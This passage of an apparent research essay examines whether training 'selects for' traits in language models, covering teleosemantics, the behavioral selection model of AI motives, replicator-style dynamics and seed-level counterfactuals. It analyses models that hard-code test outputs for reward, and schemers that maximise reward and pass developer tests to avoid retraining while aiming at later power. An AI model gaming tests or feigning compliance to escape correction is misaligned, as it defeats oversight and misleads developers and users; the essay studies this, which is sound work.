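Some of these differences matter less than others. Practical training methods also differ from one another in step size, and nobody concludes that only one of them is really gradient descent. Evolution and gradient descent also share more than randomness, since both move systematically in the direction that improves the score. So the analogy has a loose basis. It is loosest for conclusions about minds, because evolution acts on genomes, which affect what animals learn only indirectly, while gradient steps directly change the machinery that produces a model's behavior.

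A gradient depends only on the loss at nearby settings of the weights, not on how well a distant setting would do. Two distant solutions can compete in a population, but a run that settles into one of them may never have come near the other. In the earlier example with the product a·b, the run ended near a = b = 1.73, and the loss at a = b = −1.73 had no effect on it. It would therefore be wrong to say that training selected the positive pair over the negative one, even though every step toward the positive pair happened because it lowered the loss.

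### Parts of a model that compete

A population might also exist inside the model. This idea has a precedent in the selected effects theory of function, from the philosophy of biology. According to that theory, a trait's function is the effect it was selected for, so the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound. Traditional versions apply only to things that reproduce, but Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops this requirement. On his account, a trait gets its function from an activity that contributed to its bearer's "differential reproduction, or differential retention, within a population".

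In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau describe a rat that enters a new place containing edible red things and inedible blue things. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers feeding. The rat is rewarded for eating red things but not for trying to eat blue ones, so its brain keeps the connection from the red neuron and eliminates the other. The surviving connection now has the function of causing feeding. No connection reproduced, and the population consisted of two connections in one brain.

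The theory has to require a population, or it gives absurd results. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks that resisting erosion is the function of their hardness. Garson and Papineau exclude the rocks because one rock's erosion has no effect on another's, whereas connections in a brain compete. Garson has since considered rocks that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain. These rocks do affect one another's survival, and he accepts that this objection requires a substantive revision of the theory.

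Bourrat (2021) criticizes the requirement that individuals interact. According to Garson, the criticism is that biologists use the word "population" in several ways and Garson picked one without justification. Lewontin, for instance, imagined two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other, and he counted the result as natural selection. Garson answers that functions are supposed to be facts of nature. He argues that whether individuals affect one another is such a fact, while a group like "the wolf population of Idaho" depends on where someone chooses to draw a boundary.

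Parts of a neural network easily meet the requirement for interaction. Suppose that a model's output is a + 3b, the right answer is 6, and both weights start at zero. A change in b affects the output three times as much as an equal change in a, so gradient steps move b three times as fast. Training ends at a = 0.6 and b = 1.8, with b supplying 90% of the output. If b had been held at zero, a would have grown to 6 and supplied the whole output. Because b grew, it left less error for a to correct, and a stopped growing at 0.6. In this sense parts of a model compete, and some writers on AI motives describe training as a process in which cognitive patterns gain or lose influence.

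The changes also depend on the parts' effects, which is what makes the rat's case one of selection. Garson and Papineau contrast that case with a kind of learning in which neurons that fire together become connected whatever the results. Such learning may be useful, but no connection survives because of its effects. Some changes in a training run are also independent of effects. For example, weight decay, a common setting, shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of what the weight does.

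A network has no obvious list of competitors. Its individual weights are as distinct as the connections in a brain, which can vanish one by one, but the parts that people want to explain are usually circuits or motives, which can overlap and share weights. If a researcher can divide the same network into competing parts in several equally good ways, the population depends on the researcher's choice, much like the wolves of Idaho. The idea of selection therefore works best when someone has already identified two parts, shown that they affect the same output, and tracked both through training.

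### Sampled answers as a population

Reinforcement learning has a more concrete population, the model's several attempts at each task. The attempts differ, and those that score well have more influence on what the model does next. *Value Dynamics*, a five-week project from a BlueDot course cohort, tested how far the mathematics of breeding can predict the outcome of a similar loop.

The experimenter first fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to be either risk-seeking or inclined to write insecure code. The models then went through repeated rounds of selection. In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt, a judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two that did best, and the model trained on those. The experimenter then measured the disposition again on separate prompts. Risk-seeking was measured as the share of answers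 that chose the risky gamble, and insecure code as a score from 0 to 1 for how insecure the model's answers were to three questions about its own coding habits.

Two quantities from each round were supposed to predict the change. Spread is the standard deviation of the disposition among the six candidates, and agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the disposition. If three of the six candidates choose the risky gamble, the spread is 0.5. A judge in perfect agreement keeps two risky answers, so the average rises from 0.5 in the pool to 1 among the answers kept. That increase of 0.5 is the spread (0.5) times the agreement (1). If all six candidates are risky, the spread is zero and no judge can change the average by choosing among them.

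Across 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the difference between the kept answers and the pool. The step from the kept answers to the retrained model also went much as a breeder would expect. Over 340 rounds, predicting that the model's next value would equal the average of the kept answers gave an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. Forecasts of a run's final value that used only first-round measurements had an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for predicting no change.

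These loops meet all of Lewontin's conditions, and the project measured each one. The candidates varied, the judge kept only some of them, and the retrained model resembled the answers that were kept. The results of the two interventions are also consistent with selection, although each was a single experiment. In one run, the candidates had become nearly identical and the disposition was not changing. Adding answers from the original model restored the variation, and the disposition began to change. In another, risk-seeking had risen almost to the top of the scale, and it fell after the original judge was replaced with one that always preferred the least risky answer.

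The second intervention also separates "selection for" from "selection of". Agreement is a correlation, so even when it is high, a judge may favor risky answers for another reason, for example because they are more confident or better written. The replacement judge scored answers only by their riskiness, so that run selected against risk-seeking by construction.

Forecasts based on a judge's first-round agreement can also fail, because agreement depends on the candidates being judged and training keeps changing them. In one group of runs that differed only in their seeds, agreement drifted enough to send some runs up and others down, which these forecasts could not anticipate. The loops were also short, the models were small, and the project lists a comparison with online reinforcement learning as future work. Its numbers may not carry over to a frontier model that learns from rewards, even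 if the conditions for selection do.

Treating answers as the population also helps with claims about one model. Garson, following Sober, doubts that natural selection can explain why one particular zebra, Amadi, has stripes. Selection explains how common stripes are among zebras, but Amadi has stripes because of the genes it inherited and the way it developed. If the population were a collection of models, selection might likewise explain why special-casing is common among them without explaining why this model does it. But if the population is one model's answers, the model's rate of special-casing is a frequency in that population, so selection can explain it.

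This answer doesn't cover pretraining, where the model makes no attempts for a grader to compare. Each update instead raises the probability of the word that came next in the text. Anyone who says pretraining selected for a circuit therefore has to rely on competition among the model's parts or on something like Arthur's cumulative selection.

### Whether selection gives internal states a function

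It may not matter much to the causal claim about special-casing which of these processes we call "selection", because special-casing either became more likely because it earned reward or it didn't. The choice matters more to philosophers who want to know whether a language model's internal states represent the world. According to teleosemantics, a state represents something if it has the function of carrying information about that thing, and the function usually comes from selection. On this view, when a model states a falsehood, we can ask whether a part of it malfunctioned or every part did what training selected it to do.

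Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training is "a form of selection" that can give internal states functions that concern the world. Their clearest case is training on human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Updates then make truthful answers more likely and strengthen internal states that carry information about the facts and so help produce those answers. Those states acquire the function of tracking the facts, even if they sometimes fail to do so.

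Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more cautious argument about pretraining. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorizing sentences. Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves from transcripts of Othello games, developed internal states that recorded whether each square was empty, held by the player to move, or held by the opponent. When researchers altered the state for one square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquired the function of tracking the board because doing so helped the model predict legal moves. They expect the argument to hold for general language models only in limited domains.

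The Othello experiment is good evidence that the finished model uses its record of the board, but weaker evidence that the record is there because it was useful during training, which is the claim that matters for its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random initial weights happen to match those of a trained model. They accept that the untrained model's states would have no functions and represent nothing, even though the two models would behave identically. If that is right, no test of the final weights alone can settle whether a state has a function.

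On the other side, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that language models have serious difficulty meeting the requirement of a selection history of the right kind. It concludes that the states of pretrained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs rather than the world itself. Cojocariu (2026) makes a similar objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*. He argues that teleosemantics gained its credibility from animals whose survival depended on feeding and fleeing, whereas language models are selected for adequate language and get their connection to the world from human raters.

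This resembles the question of whether training selected for passing the tests or for doing what the user wants. When a rater holds a false belief, a true answer that contradicts it gets the lower rating, so the rating depends directly on the belief. But if the rater looks up the facts, an answer's accuracy raises its rating by affecting what the rater believes. Training then selects for accuracy as well as for agreement with the rater, just as it selected for correct programs when the tests were good. Sober's distinction does not determine which step in such a chain an internal state represents. The objection about borrowed connections is also weaker when no person does the rating, as when a computer runs a model's program and checks the result.

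The dispute also depends on whether functions need a population. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the philosopher Nicholas Shea's approach, in which three processes can stabilize a behavior and so determine what counts as success: natural selection, a contribution to the persistence of a single system, and learning from feedback. On that approach, feedback during training could be enough for a function even if a run contains no population. Garson's theory requires a population, so someone would first have to find one among the model's parts or its answers. And if selection took place only among whole models and their descendants, a circuit that first appeared in this run would have no selected function yet, even if its effect on reward fully explained why it was there.

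## The behavioral selection model of AI motivations

The parts of a network can gain and lose influence over its output, whether or not they form a population in the biological sense. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, use this idea to predict motives in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Their central principle is that an AI will probably have internal patterns that affect its behavior in ways that strengthen those patterns.

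The behavioral selection model is presented as mostly a repackaging of older arguments, which had led to very different forecasts. Some researchers expected powerful AIs to pursue reward for its own sake. Others expected a patchwork of situation-specific habits, or an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each forecast was justified on the grounds that an AI with the predicted motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning rewards.

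### From a pattern to influence in deployment

A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that affects what the model does, perhaps only in certain situations. In the coding model, a pattern might be "if a test file is visible, copy its expected outputs into the program". A pattern's influence is how differently the model would act without it. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that one way to measure influence is to disable the pattern and calculate the KL divergence between the model's action probabilities with and without it. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

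Suppose that early in training the model hard-codes in 15% of attempts, and in 10% with the copying pattern disabled, so the divergence is about 0.01. Later the model hard-codes in 60% of attempts, and still in 10% with the pattern disabled, so the divergence is about 0.55. The pattern has gained influence, which is all that "being selected" means in the behavioral selection model. This definition doesn't depend on why the influence grew, so a pattern can be selected without any selection *for* it.

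In the behavioral selection model, a motivation is a pattern that favors actions it "believes" will lead to some outcome X. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a pattern an X-seeker. They use the term to describe how inputs lead to outputs, without claiming that the network has a separate part for each motive. The definition can fit any behavior, because even a rote habit can count as seeking the action itself. So attributing a motive to a checkpoint explains little unless it helps predict what the checkpoint will do in new situations.

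To work out which patterns grow, they draw a causal graph for a coding agent. The agent's actions affect how many tests pass and what score the result gets from a reward model, a second network that rates answers. The reward is the sum of the two. Reward causes updates, and the updates determine which patterns still have influence in deployment, when people use the finished model.

To trace the copying pattern through this graph, suppose a task has ten tests and the reward model gives up to five points. An honest general program passes seven tests and gets four points, for a reward of 11. When the copying pattern prevails, the program is a lookup table, which passes all ten tests but gets only two points, for a reward of 12. The lookup tables score above the average for the task, so the update makes them more likely by changing the weights that contributed to writing them, including those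 that carry out the copying. The pattern then has more influence on the next task of this kind, and if this continues to the end of the run, the pattern reaches deployment. If the reward model had given lookup tables no points, their reward would have been 10, and the pattern would have lost influence even though the tables still passed every test.

Whether training selects for a motive can depend on how the AI pursues it. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it edits the file without changing the actual reward, the motive gains no influence. If its best option is to pass more tests, which raises both the logged number and the actual reward, the motive gains influence like any other that leads to passing tests.

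### Why different motives can tie

In this model, a motive's fitness is how much influence it gains through the behavior it produces. Mallen and Shlegeris find three kinds of motive that have maximum fitness in their graph.

- A reward-seeker aims at reward itself. In the graph, reward is the only cause of being selected, so whatever serves this aim also strengthens it. Reward-seekers belong to a wider class, fitness-seekers, that pursue influence in deployment or something that closely causes it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seekers have no special status within that class.
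- A schemer aims at something that its influence in deployment would bring about, such as a world with more paperclips in the long run. It has to come through training intact to pursue this, so it earns as much reward as it can.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, in the proportions that happen to maximize reward. None of them needs to be about reward.

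Suppose a test wrongly expects 3 where the user's specification calls for 2. The reward-seeker returns 3 because that earns reward, the schemer returns 3 to get through training, and the kludge returns 3 because it has a drive to pass tests, even wrong ones. All three get the same reward and the same update, so a developer can't tell from the reward which of the three a checkpoint is. A model that wanted to do what the user asked would return 2 and lose reward, so the motive the developer intended is less fit than the other three when the scoring has flaws.

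Later, a kludge may keep acting much as it did in training, while a schemer will probably try to gain lasting power, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. Developers can look for some of these differences before release with what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which they credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, but an AI that seeks influence in deployment refuses, because accepting would prompt the developers to retrain it.

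If developers then discard or retrain the models that fail, they add the kind of selection among whole models that Dalla Riva described. This helps against reward-seekers, but it may favor a competent schemer, which wants to be deployed and so has a reason to pass.

The tie is also an idealization. A schemer could mistake a trap for a real opportunity to act on its goal, and lose influence when the developers notice. A kludge does worse whenever training includes a kind of task it has no suitable habit for. If the model knows which actions would score well on that task, updates will strengthen whatever more general motive leads to those actions. But a developer who uses only a few kinds of reward might never present such a task, and then one narrow motive for each kind of reward would be enough.

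### What implicit priors add

Fitness alone leaves several candidate motives, so the behavioral selection model has a second component, "implicit priors". These are all the considerations, apart from selection on behavior, that make a motive more or less likely. The name is an analogy with Bayesian inference, which combines a prior probability with evidence. If two motives have equal fitness, the odds between them after training are the same as the prior odds.

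Mallen and Shlegeris list several sources of such priors, which favor different motivations. Pretraining favors motives that are common in human text. One general motive may take fewer weights to represent than a long list of habits, which favors reward-seekers and schemers. Habits are quicker to carry out than reasoning about consequences, which favors kludges. There are far more long-term goals that would produce a schemer than there are ways to be a fitness-seeker, which favors schemers. But a schemer that only earns reward in training might gradually lose its unused goal and become a reward-seeker.

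The argument from the number of possible goals is the weakest. A commenter on the post objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which networks training tends to produce. This seems right, because anyone can add conceivable goals to the list without making training more likely to produce them.

Selection explains speed only partly. If the developer penalizes long answers, the resulting preference for quick reasoning comes from ordinary selection, because the penalty is part of the reward. But a network also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute in sequence before producing each word, regardless of the reward.

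The category of priors is convenient for forecasting but less so for explaining. It groups habits left over from pretraining with inductive biases of the optimizer, even though the two need different remedies. It also doesn't easily cover a trait that arose by chance from one run's random seed, because a prior describes what is likely across runs.

### An illustration with growth rates

This example uses invented numbers to show how priors and fitness combine. Three patterns in a model start with different shares of the influence over its actions. At each step, every share grows by a fixed factor, and then the shares are rescaled to add up to 1.

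| Pattern | Growth per step | Share at start | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| B | 1.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| C | 1.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

After 50 steps, C, the fittest pattern, still has the smallest share, and a tester would describe the model in terms of A. C overtakes A at step 93. If C had started ten times rarer, this would have taken about 47 steps longer, and if C had started at exactly zero, it would never have happened. Pattern B's share peaks at 24% around step 84 and then declines. B's growth factor never changes, but by then C has raised the average growth factor above B's. So a pattern's share can shrink late in a run even though selection favored it earlier.

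Biologists call the continuous version of this calculation the replicator equation, and a similar equation follows from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation in which the change in an answer's probability is the learning rate times the answer's current probability times a term that acts like fitness. The fitness-like term includes spillover from updates on other answers. Two further terms represent noise from the choice of prompts and the sampling of attempts.

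The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested a forecast of this kind on real training runs. Its developers measured how common each behavior was after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and before reinforcement learning. They also measured each behavior's advantage, which is how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. They then predicted the changes with a replicator-type equation, using a learning constant fitted on a single run. Across 318 runs, the correlation between predicted and actual gains on the components of the reward was 0.79. The developers used the same constant to predict whether a misbehavior would become more or less common under different reward functions.

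This is good evidence that starting frequency and advantage together predict much of the outcome, though a correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. The evidence is also about behaviors, which testers can count before training starts. When two motives produce the same behavior, nobody can yet count how often a model acts from each.

### Starting conditions

In the table, two patterns with the same growth factor would keep the same ratio. Ordinary policy-gradient training (the reward-based kind in the first section's example) can change that ratio even when two patterns earn equal reward. The AI safety group Geodesic showed this in July 2026 with a toy model that chooses among three actions. Each action has an adjustable score, which is updated in proportion to the action's current probability times its advantage over the average reward.

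Suppose actions A and B both earn a reward of 1, action C earns 0, and their probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The average reward is 0.3, so A and B have the same advantage, 0.7. With a learning rate of 1, one training step raises A's score by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and B's by only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so A goes from twice as likely as B to about 2.145 times as likely. Geodesic proves that under smooth training this ratio keeps growing as long as some worse action remains. The action that starts ahead comes to dominate, even though both earn the same reward.

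When A and B start out equal, chance determines which one training favors. In simulations with sampled attempts, some runs favored A and others favored B, and the split was more extreme with small batches and large steps.

Geodesic also gave the actions unequal rewards. Honest attempts earned 0.8 on average, because the model could solve only 80% of the tasks, and hacking always earned 1. When the two actions started out equally likely, the model learned to hack. When hacking started out rare enough, the model first learned to solve the tasks honestly and only later drifted to hacking. In this toy model, the best-rewarded action always comes to dominate if smooth training continues forever, so a favorable start only delays hacking. In sampled runs, the length of the delay was also uncertain, because a few early hacks could set off the growth of hacking.

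The last version replaces actions with motives. An aligned motive and a misaligned one succeed equally often on the training tasks, but the misaligned one fails on new tasks. Geodesic ran three simulations that differed only in the starting mix of the two. All three performed identically during training, but only the run that started with more of the aligned motive did well on the new tasks. The simulation assumes that the two motives behave alike in training, so it can't show that real models contain such pairs. It does show that if they do, a developer couldn't tell from the entire reward curve which motive was becoming dominant.

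### Variety in training

*Physics of RL*, from March 2026, presents a toy model of when reward-seeking reasoning should take over from habits that earn reward without any thought of it. The toy model classifies each attempt as one or the other. For each training environment, it tracks how often the AI reasons about reward and how well the AI performs with and without that reasoning. The more the AI uses either approach, the faster it improves at that approach. Reward-seeking reasoning and skill in one environment also carry over to similar ones.

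With a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over the local habit if it starts out more effective and the habit doesn't improve too fast, or if it starts out equally effective and improves faster. With many environments, reward-seeking has a further advantage if it carries over between them better than the habits do. In the simulations, training on more environments could offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary between reward-seeking winning and the habits winning was roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

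These results depend on strong assumptions, several of which the post calls unrealistic. For example, the simulations assume that getting better at a task by habit doesn't help a model that reasons about reward, and that the effects of different environments add up. They also assume that reward-seeking is more effective on average than direct skill and carries over at least as well. If habits specific to each task made the best strategies easier to find, more varied environments might not help reward-seeking at all.

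Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. Teun van der Weij and coauthors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several reinforcement learning setups and models. The framework deals with how often a trait appears, so it applies to a motive only if someone can tell which attempts show that motive.

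The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a task-specific habit grows by a factor of 1.05 with each update on its own task, and a general strategy grows by a factor of 1.02 with each update on any task. If all 200 updates are on one task, the habit grows about 17,000-fold and the general strategy 52-fold. If the updates are spread evenly over 20 tasks, each habit gets only 10 updates and grows 1.6-fold, while the general strategy still grows 52-fold. This calculation assumes that the general strategy carries over completely from task to task, which has to be measured.

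Variety in the training tasks would also favor traits other than reward-seeking, such as a sincere habit of reading the user's request carefully or skill at arithmetic, because these work on every task too. Reward-seeking has an edge over careful reading only where the scoring rewards something other than what the user asked for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found more reward-seeking in later checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which is some evidence that it grows in practice, but comparing checkpoints can't isolate the effect of variety.

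### Objections, and what the model is about

The most serious omission is that a capable AI might reflect on its own motives and revise them. Oliver Habryka, who works on the forum LessWrong, expects such reflection to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. Mallen largely agreed in a May 2026 clarification, writing that reflection and deliberation might even be the dominant cause. He compared AIs with people, who owe many of their motives to culture rather than to selection on behavior in the ancestral environment. He expects AI motives to change in a similar way during deployment, once models can remember more and communicate better with their copies. If so, knowing what training selected for could still tell us little about what an AI wants a year later.

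Another objection concerns behaviors that a model never tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without certain reward hacks simply because they never attempted them. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* likewise argues that exploration determines which motives the reward function evaluates. In the growth-rate table, an untried behavior is a pattern that starts at zero. The behavioral selection model can accommodate such a pattern by giving it a very low prior, but a developer would need to know in advance what the AI will and won't try.

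Mallen also clarifies that all the fittest patterns produce the same behavior in training, with a footnote explaining that this assumes a unique optimum. There is often more than one optimum. If two different programs both earn the top reward, a kludge might always write the shorter one, while a schemer writes whichever suits its later plans. The motives would still be equally fit, but the training transcripts could differ. This helps researchers because they can look for differences that the reward doesn't show.

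Path dependence is a more serious problem for the behavioral selection model. Suppose an AI tries a crude hack early in training, is penalized a few times and never tries anything like it again, although a subtler version would have earned more reward than honest work. The causal graph shows one typical episode, so it leaves out the order in which things happened. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this sort of history somewhat plausible and accept that the behavioral selection model won't be very helpful if such histories are common.

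Zhong (2026) gives an extreme example in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. Zhong trained a small chat model 60 times from the same weights, with the same prompts in the same order, and let the model choose its own rewards. The results ranged from models that claimed humanlike feelings to one that praised its own answers as "a full Band 10/10". Runs would presumably vary less with a fixed reward function than with one that changes along with the model, so these results are weak evidence of how much ordinary training varies.

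The behavioral selection model is best read as a forecast, made before training, of which motives a training recipe makes more likely across all the runs it could produce with different seeds. The forecast uses the reward, the likely effects of each motive and some guesses about priors, but no record of what happened in a particular run.

The behavioral selection model does not always predict what a typical trained model will do, either. In Geodesic's toy example, two actions earn equal reward and start out equally likely. The average share of each action over many runs stays at or below one half, but many individual runs end up almost entirely with one action. Predicting an even mixture would therefore misdescribe nearly every model, even though it matches the average.

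The definitions still apply to a single run, where any of the four explanations from the first section could account for the copying pattern's influence. The causal graph makes reward a reasonable guess for a model trained on weak tests. To check that guess, a researcher would need to know how often the model wrote lookup tables before reinforcement learning began, what reward those attempts received, and how the model changed afterward.

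## Counterfactuals over a population of possible runs

If training selected for special-casing, then models trained by the same recipe should special-case less often once special-casing stops paying. To state this exactly, let P(s, a) be 1 if seed s under recipe a yields a final checkpoint with property P, and 0 if it does not. For the coding model, P could be special-casing on more than 5% of a fixed set of tasks. The comparison needs three definitions:

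- The prevalence of P under a recipe is the share of possible runs whose final checkpoint has P. This is the average of P(s, a) over all seeds.
- The severed condition is a changed recipe in which having P no longer improves the objective, with all else as close as possible to the actual recipe.
- The selection effect is the prevalence of P under the actual recipe minus its prevalence in the severed condition.

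The definition of the selection effect is a reconstruction from two older ideas. One is Sober's view that a trait is selected for when having it causes success. The other is the potential-outcomes framework, which Jerzy Neyman introduced for farm experiments in the 1920s and Donald Rubin extended in the 1970s. In that framework, each unit has one outcome for every treatment it might receive, and the effect of a treatment is the difference between outcomes. Here the units are seeds and the treatments are recipes.

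Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) defined a similar quantity in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained 25 copies of the language model BERT from different seeds to separate facts about one checkpoint from facts about the procedure that produced it. One test measured gender bias as the correlation between a model's reading of pronouns and the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed, so a researcher with a single checkpoint could have found either a weak or a strong correlation. Further training on sentences with swapped pronouns lowered the average from 0.42 to 0.26. This average change becomes the selection effect, with its sign reversed, if we replace the bias score with a yes-or-no property P and the training on swapped pronouns with the removal of P's benefit.

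The selection effect measures whether P is present *because* it improved the objective. It can be near zero even if P raised the reward throughout training, as with the model that already hard-coded 99.9% of its attempts after pretraining.

### Ninety seeds against sixty

Suppose the whole population is 100 seeds, so there is no sampling error. If 90 of them produce a model that special-cases under the actual recipe and 60 do so in the severed condition, the selection effect is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

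A developer who has one of the 90 special-casing models may want to know how likely the model would have been to lack the habit if training had not rewarded special-casing. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Here it is the share of the 90 seeds that lose P in the severed condition.

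The totals of 90 and 60 don't determine this share, because they don't show which seeds make up the 60. Let b be the number of seeds that produce P under both recipes. The rest of the table follows:

| | P in severed condition | No P in severed condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P under actual recipe | b | 90 − b | 90 |
| No P under actual recipe | 60 − b | b − 50 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

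No cell can be negative, so b is between 50 and 60. Between 30 and 40 seeds therefore have P only under the actual recipe, and the probability of necessity is between 30/90 = 1/3 and 40/90 = 4/9. Tian and Pearl give the general bounds. If the prevalence is p under the actual recipe and q in the severed condition, the lower bound is max(0, p − q)/p and the upper bound is min(p, 1 − q)/p.

If no seed has P only in the severed condition, then b is 60 and the answer is exactly 1/3. This assumption is called monotonicity, or "no prevention" in epidemiology, where it means that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone. For the coding model, it means that rewarding special-casing never stops a model from special-casing. The assumption could fail if, in a few seeds, early rewards for lookup tables taught the model to read test files closely, and this close reading then led it to correct general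 programs.

The bounds also require that the choice of recipe be independent of the outcomes the seeds would produce. Drawing seeds blindly meets this requirement, but abandoning bad-looking runs and restarting them with new seeds violates it, because the surviving runs are no longer a random sample of the population.

A selection effect of 0.30 is compatible with very different probabilities of necessity. If 40 seeds had P under the actual recipe and 10 had it in the severed condition, the effect would again be 0.30, but at least 30 of the 40 would have lacked P without its benefit. Courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness only if it more than doubles the risk, which (without confounding) guarantees a probability of necessity above one half. In the 90-versus-60 example, special-casing is only 1.5 times as common under the actual recipe as in the severed condition. The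 probability of necessity is at most 4/9, so most of the models that special-case would have done so anyway.

The reward's effect looks larger among the 40 seeds that lack P in the severed condition. Between 30 and 40 of them acquire it when special-casing is rewarded. So the reward is usually enough to produce the habit, even though it is usually not needed.

### One seed under two recipes

Nobody can fill in the inner cells of such a table for patients, because a person who took a drug can't also be observed not having taken it. Mueller, Li and Pearl give this as the reason we can't determine from experiments alone the probability that a person benefits from a treatment, however detailed the data about that person are.

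A seed is different. A developer can train seed 17 under the actual recipe, restore the same initial weights and data order, and train seed 17 again in the severed condition. Doing this for all 100 seeds would reveal b, and monotonicity would become something to check instead of something to assume. (Unless the hardware computes identical results each time, the seed doesn't fix the outcome, and P(s, a) is a probability between 0 and 1.)

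Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained twins of this kind. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, one for each combination of eight seeds and four conditions. The four copies with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical through step 199 of 9,536. At step 200, three of the four received a batch with one of its 256 rows of text changed. Each changed row contained a short passage, and Speck and Shepard tracked how well the models learned two of these passages. Fifty steps later, for every seed, the copy that had seen a passage predicted it better than the copy that had not. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference. Because everything else had been identical, they could attribute the early difference to that one row.

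Such a pair is less informative if the seed no longer has the same influence once the recipe changes. For example, the two runs can start using the same random numbers for different choices. Suppose that in the severed condition the model's answer to an early task is one word longer. The random number that would have chosen the first word of the next answer now chooses the last word of this one, and every later draw shifts too. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, describe this problem in simulations of health and disease, where it can obscure small effects of an intervention. Their method keeps the random numbers aligned, and in some applications it cut the number of simulations needed by more than a factor of ten. A training program could similarly give each attempt at each task its own stream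 of random numbers.

Aligned random numbers don't protect against chaos, however. Weather researchers compare pairs of simulations that differ in one respect, such as the starting conditions in one region. *Seeding Chaos* (Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues, 2018) found that any such difference sends tiny changes through all the variables of the weather model, many times faster than sound. If the changes then grow, the paired forecasts can differ on a distant storm unrelated to the region under study. Training amplifies small differences too, as the one-bit changes to an image classifier showed. The changed reward does cause the severed run to differ from its twin, but the severed run may have or lack P for reasons unrelated to whether P was rewarded.

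In the extreme case, a seed's result under one recipe carries no information about its result under the other. Of the 90 seeds that have P under the actual recipe, 54 (60%) would then also have it under the severed recipe, and 36 would not. Of the other 10, 6 would have P only under the severed recipe and 4 under neither. The probability of necessity would be 36/90 = 0.4. The 6 seeds in which rewarding special-casing seems to have prevented P would reflect only chance. Pairing runs by seed would add no information, because pairing each run with a severed run from a different seed would give the same numbers on average.

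Real twins probably fall in between. Speck and Shepard found that changing one row moved the final weights 44% as far apart as changing the seed did. Yet the twins stayed in nearly the same low-loss region. Along the straight line between their weights, the loss rose only 3% as much as between models from different seeds. This is encouraging for paired comparisons, but Speck and Shepard changed only one row, once. A severed condition changes the reward whenever P appears, possibly for the whole run, and Kwok and colleagues found that even tiny disturbances make runs diverge if they come early enough. Sellam and colleagues treat two models as a pair only if both start from the same pretrained checkpoint. When they trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text, they compared the two groups as unpaired samples.

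*LocusRL* (2026) shows how much the difference between two training recipes can vary by seed. It compares recipes for language models that play games, including Connect Four. With the first three seeds, one comparison showed a deficit of 5.6 percentage points in the share of games won, all of it from a single seed. With seven more seeds, the difference averaged −0.24 points and ranged from −17 to +17. Running only one of those seeds under both recipes could have shown a large effect in either direction. *Why2Speak* (2026) measures whether a model's decisions depend on its written reasoning. With one of its rewards, the measured dependence was positive for some seeds and negative for others, although each run looked statistically significant by itself. *Why2Speak* therefore counts training runs, not test questions, as the units of the experiment. This is the right unit, because even a thousand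 test questions put to one checkpoint provide only one value of P(s, a).

The selection effect is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't depend on how the runs are paired. Good pairing does make the estimate more precise. If the 100 seeds were a sample from a larger population, the standard error of the 0.30 estimate would be about 0.057 if the paired runs were unrelated and 0.046 under monotonicity. Only the probability of necessity depends on what the same seed would have done under the other recipe.

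### What stays fixed when the seed changes

A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to several groups with different death rates, and it isn't obvious which rate is his chance of dying this year. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Prevalence has the same problem, because which runs count as "the runs that would result if only the seed were drawn again" depends on how much of the run the new seed controls.

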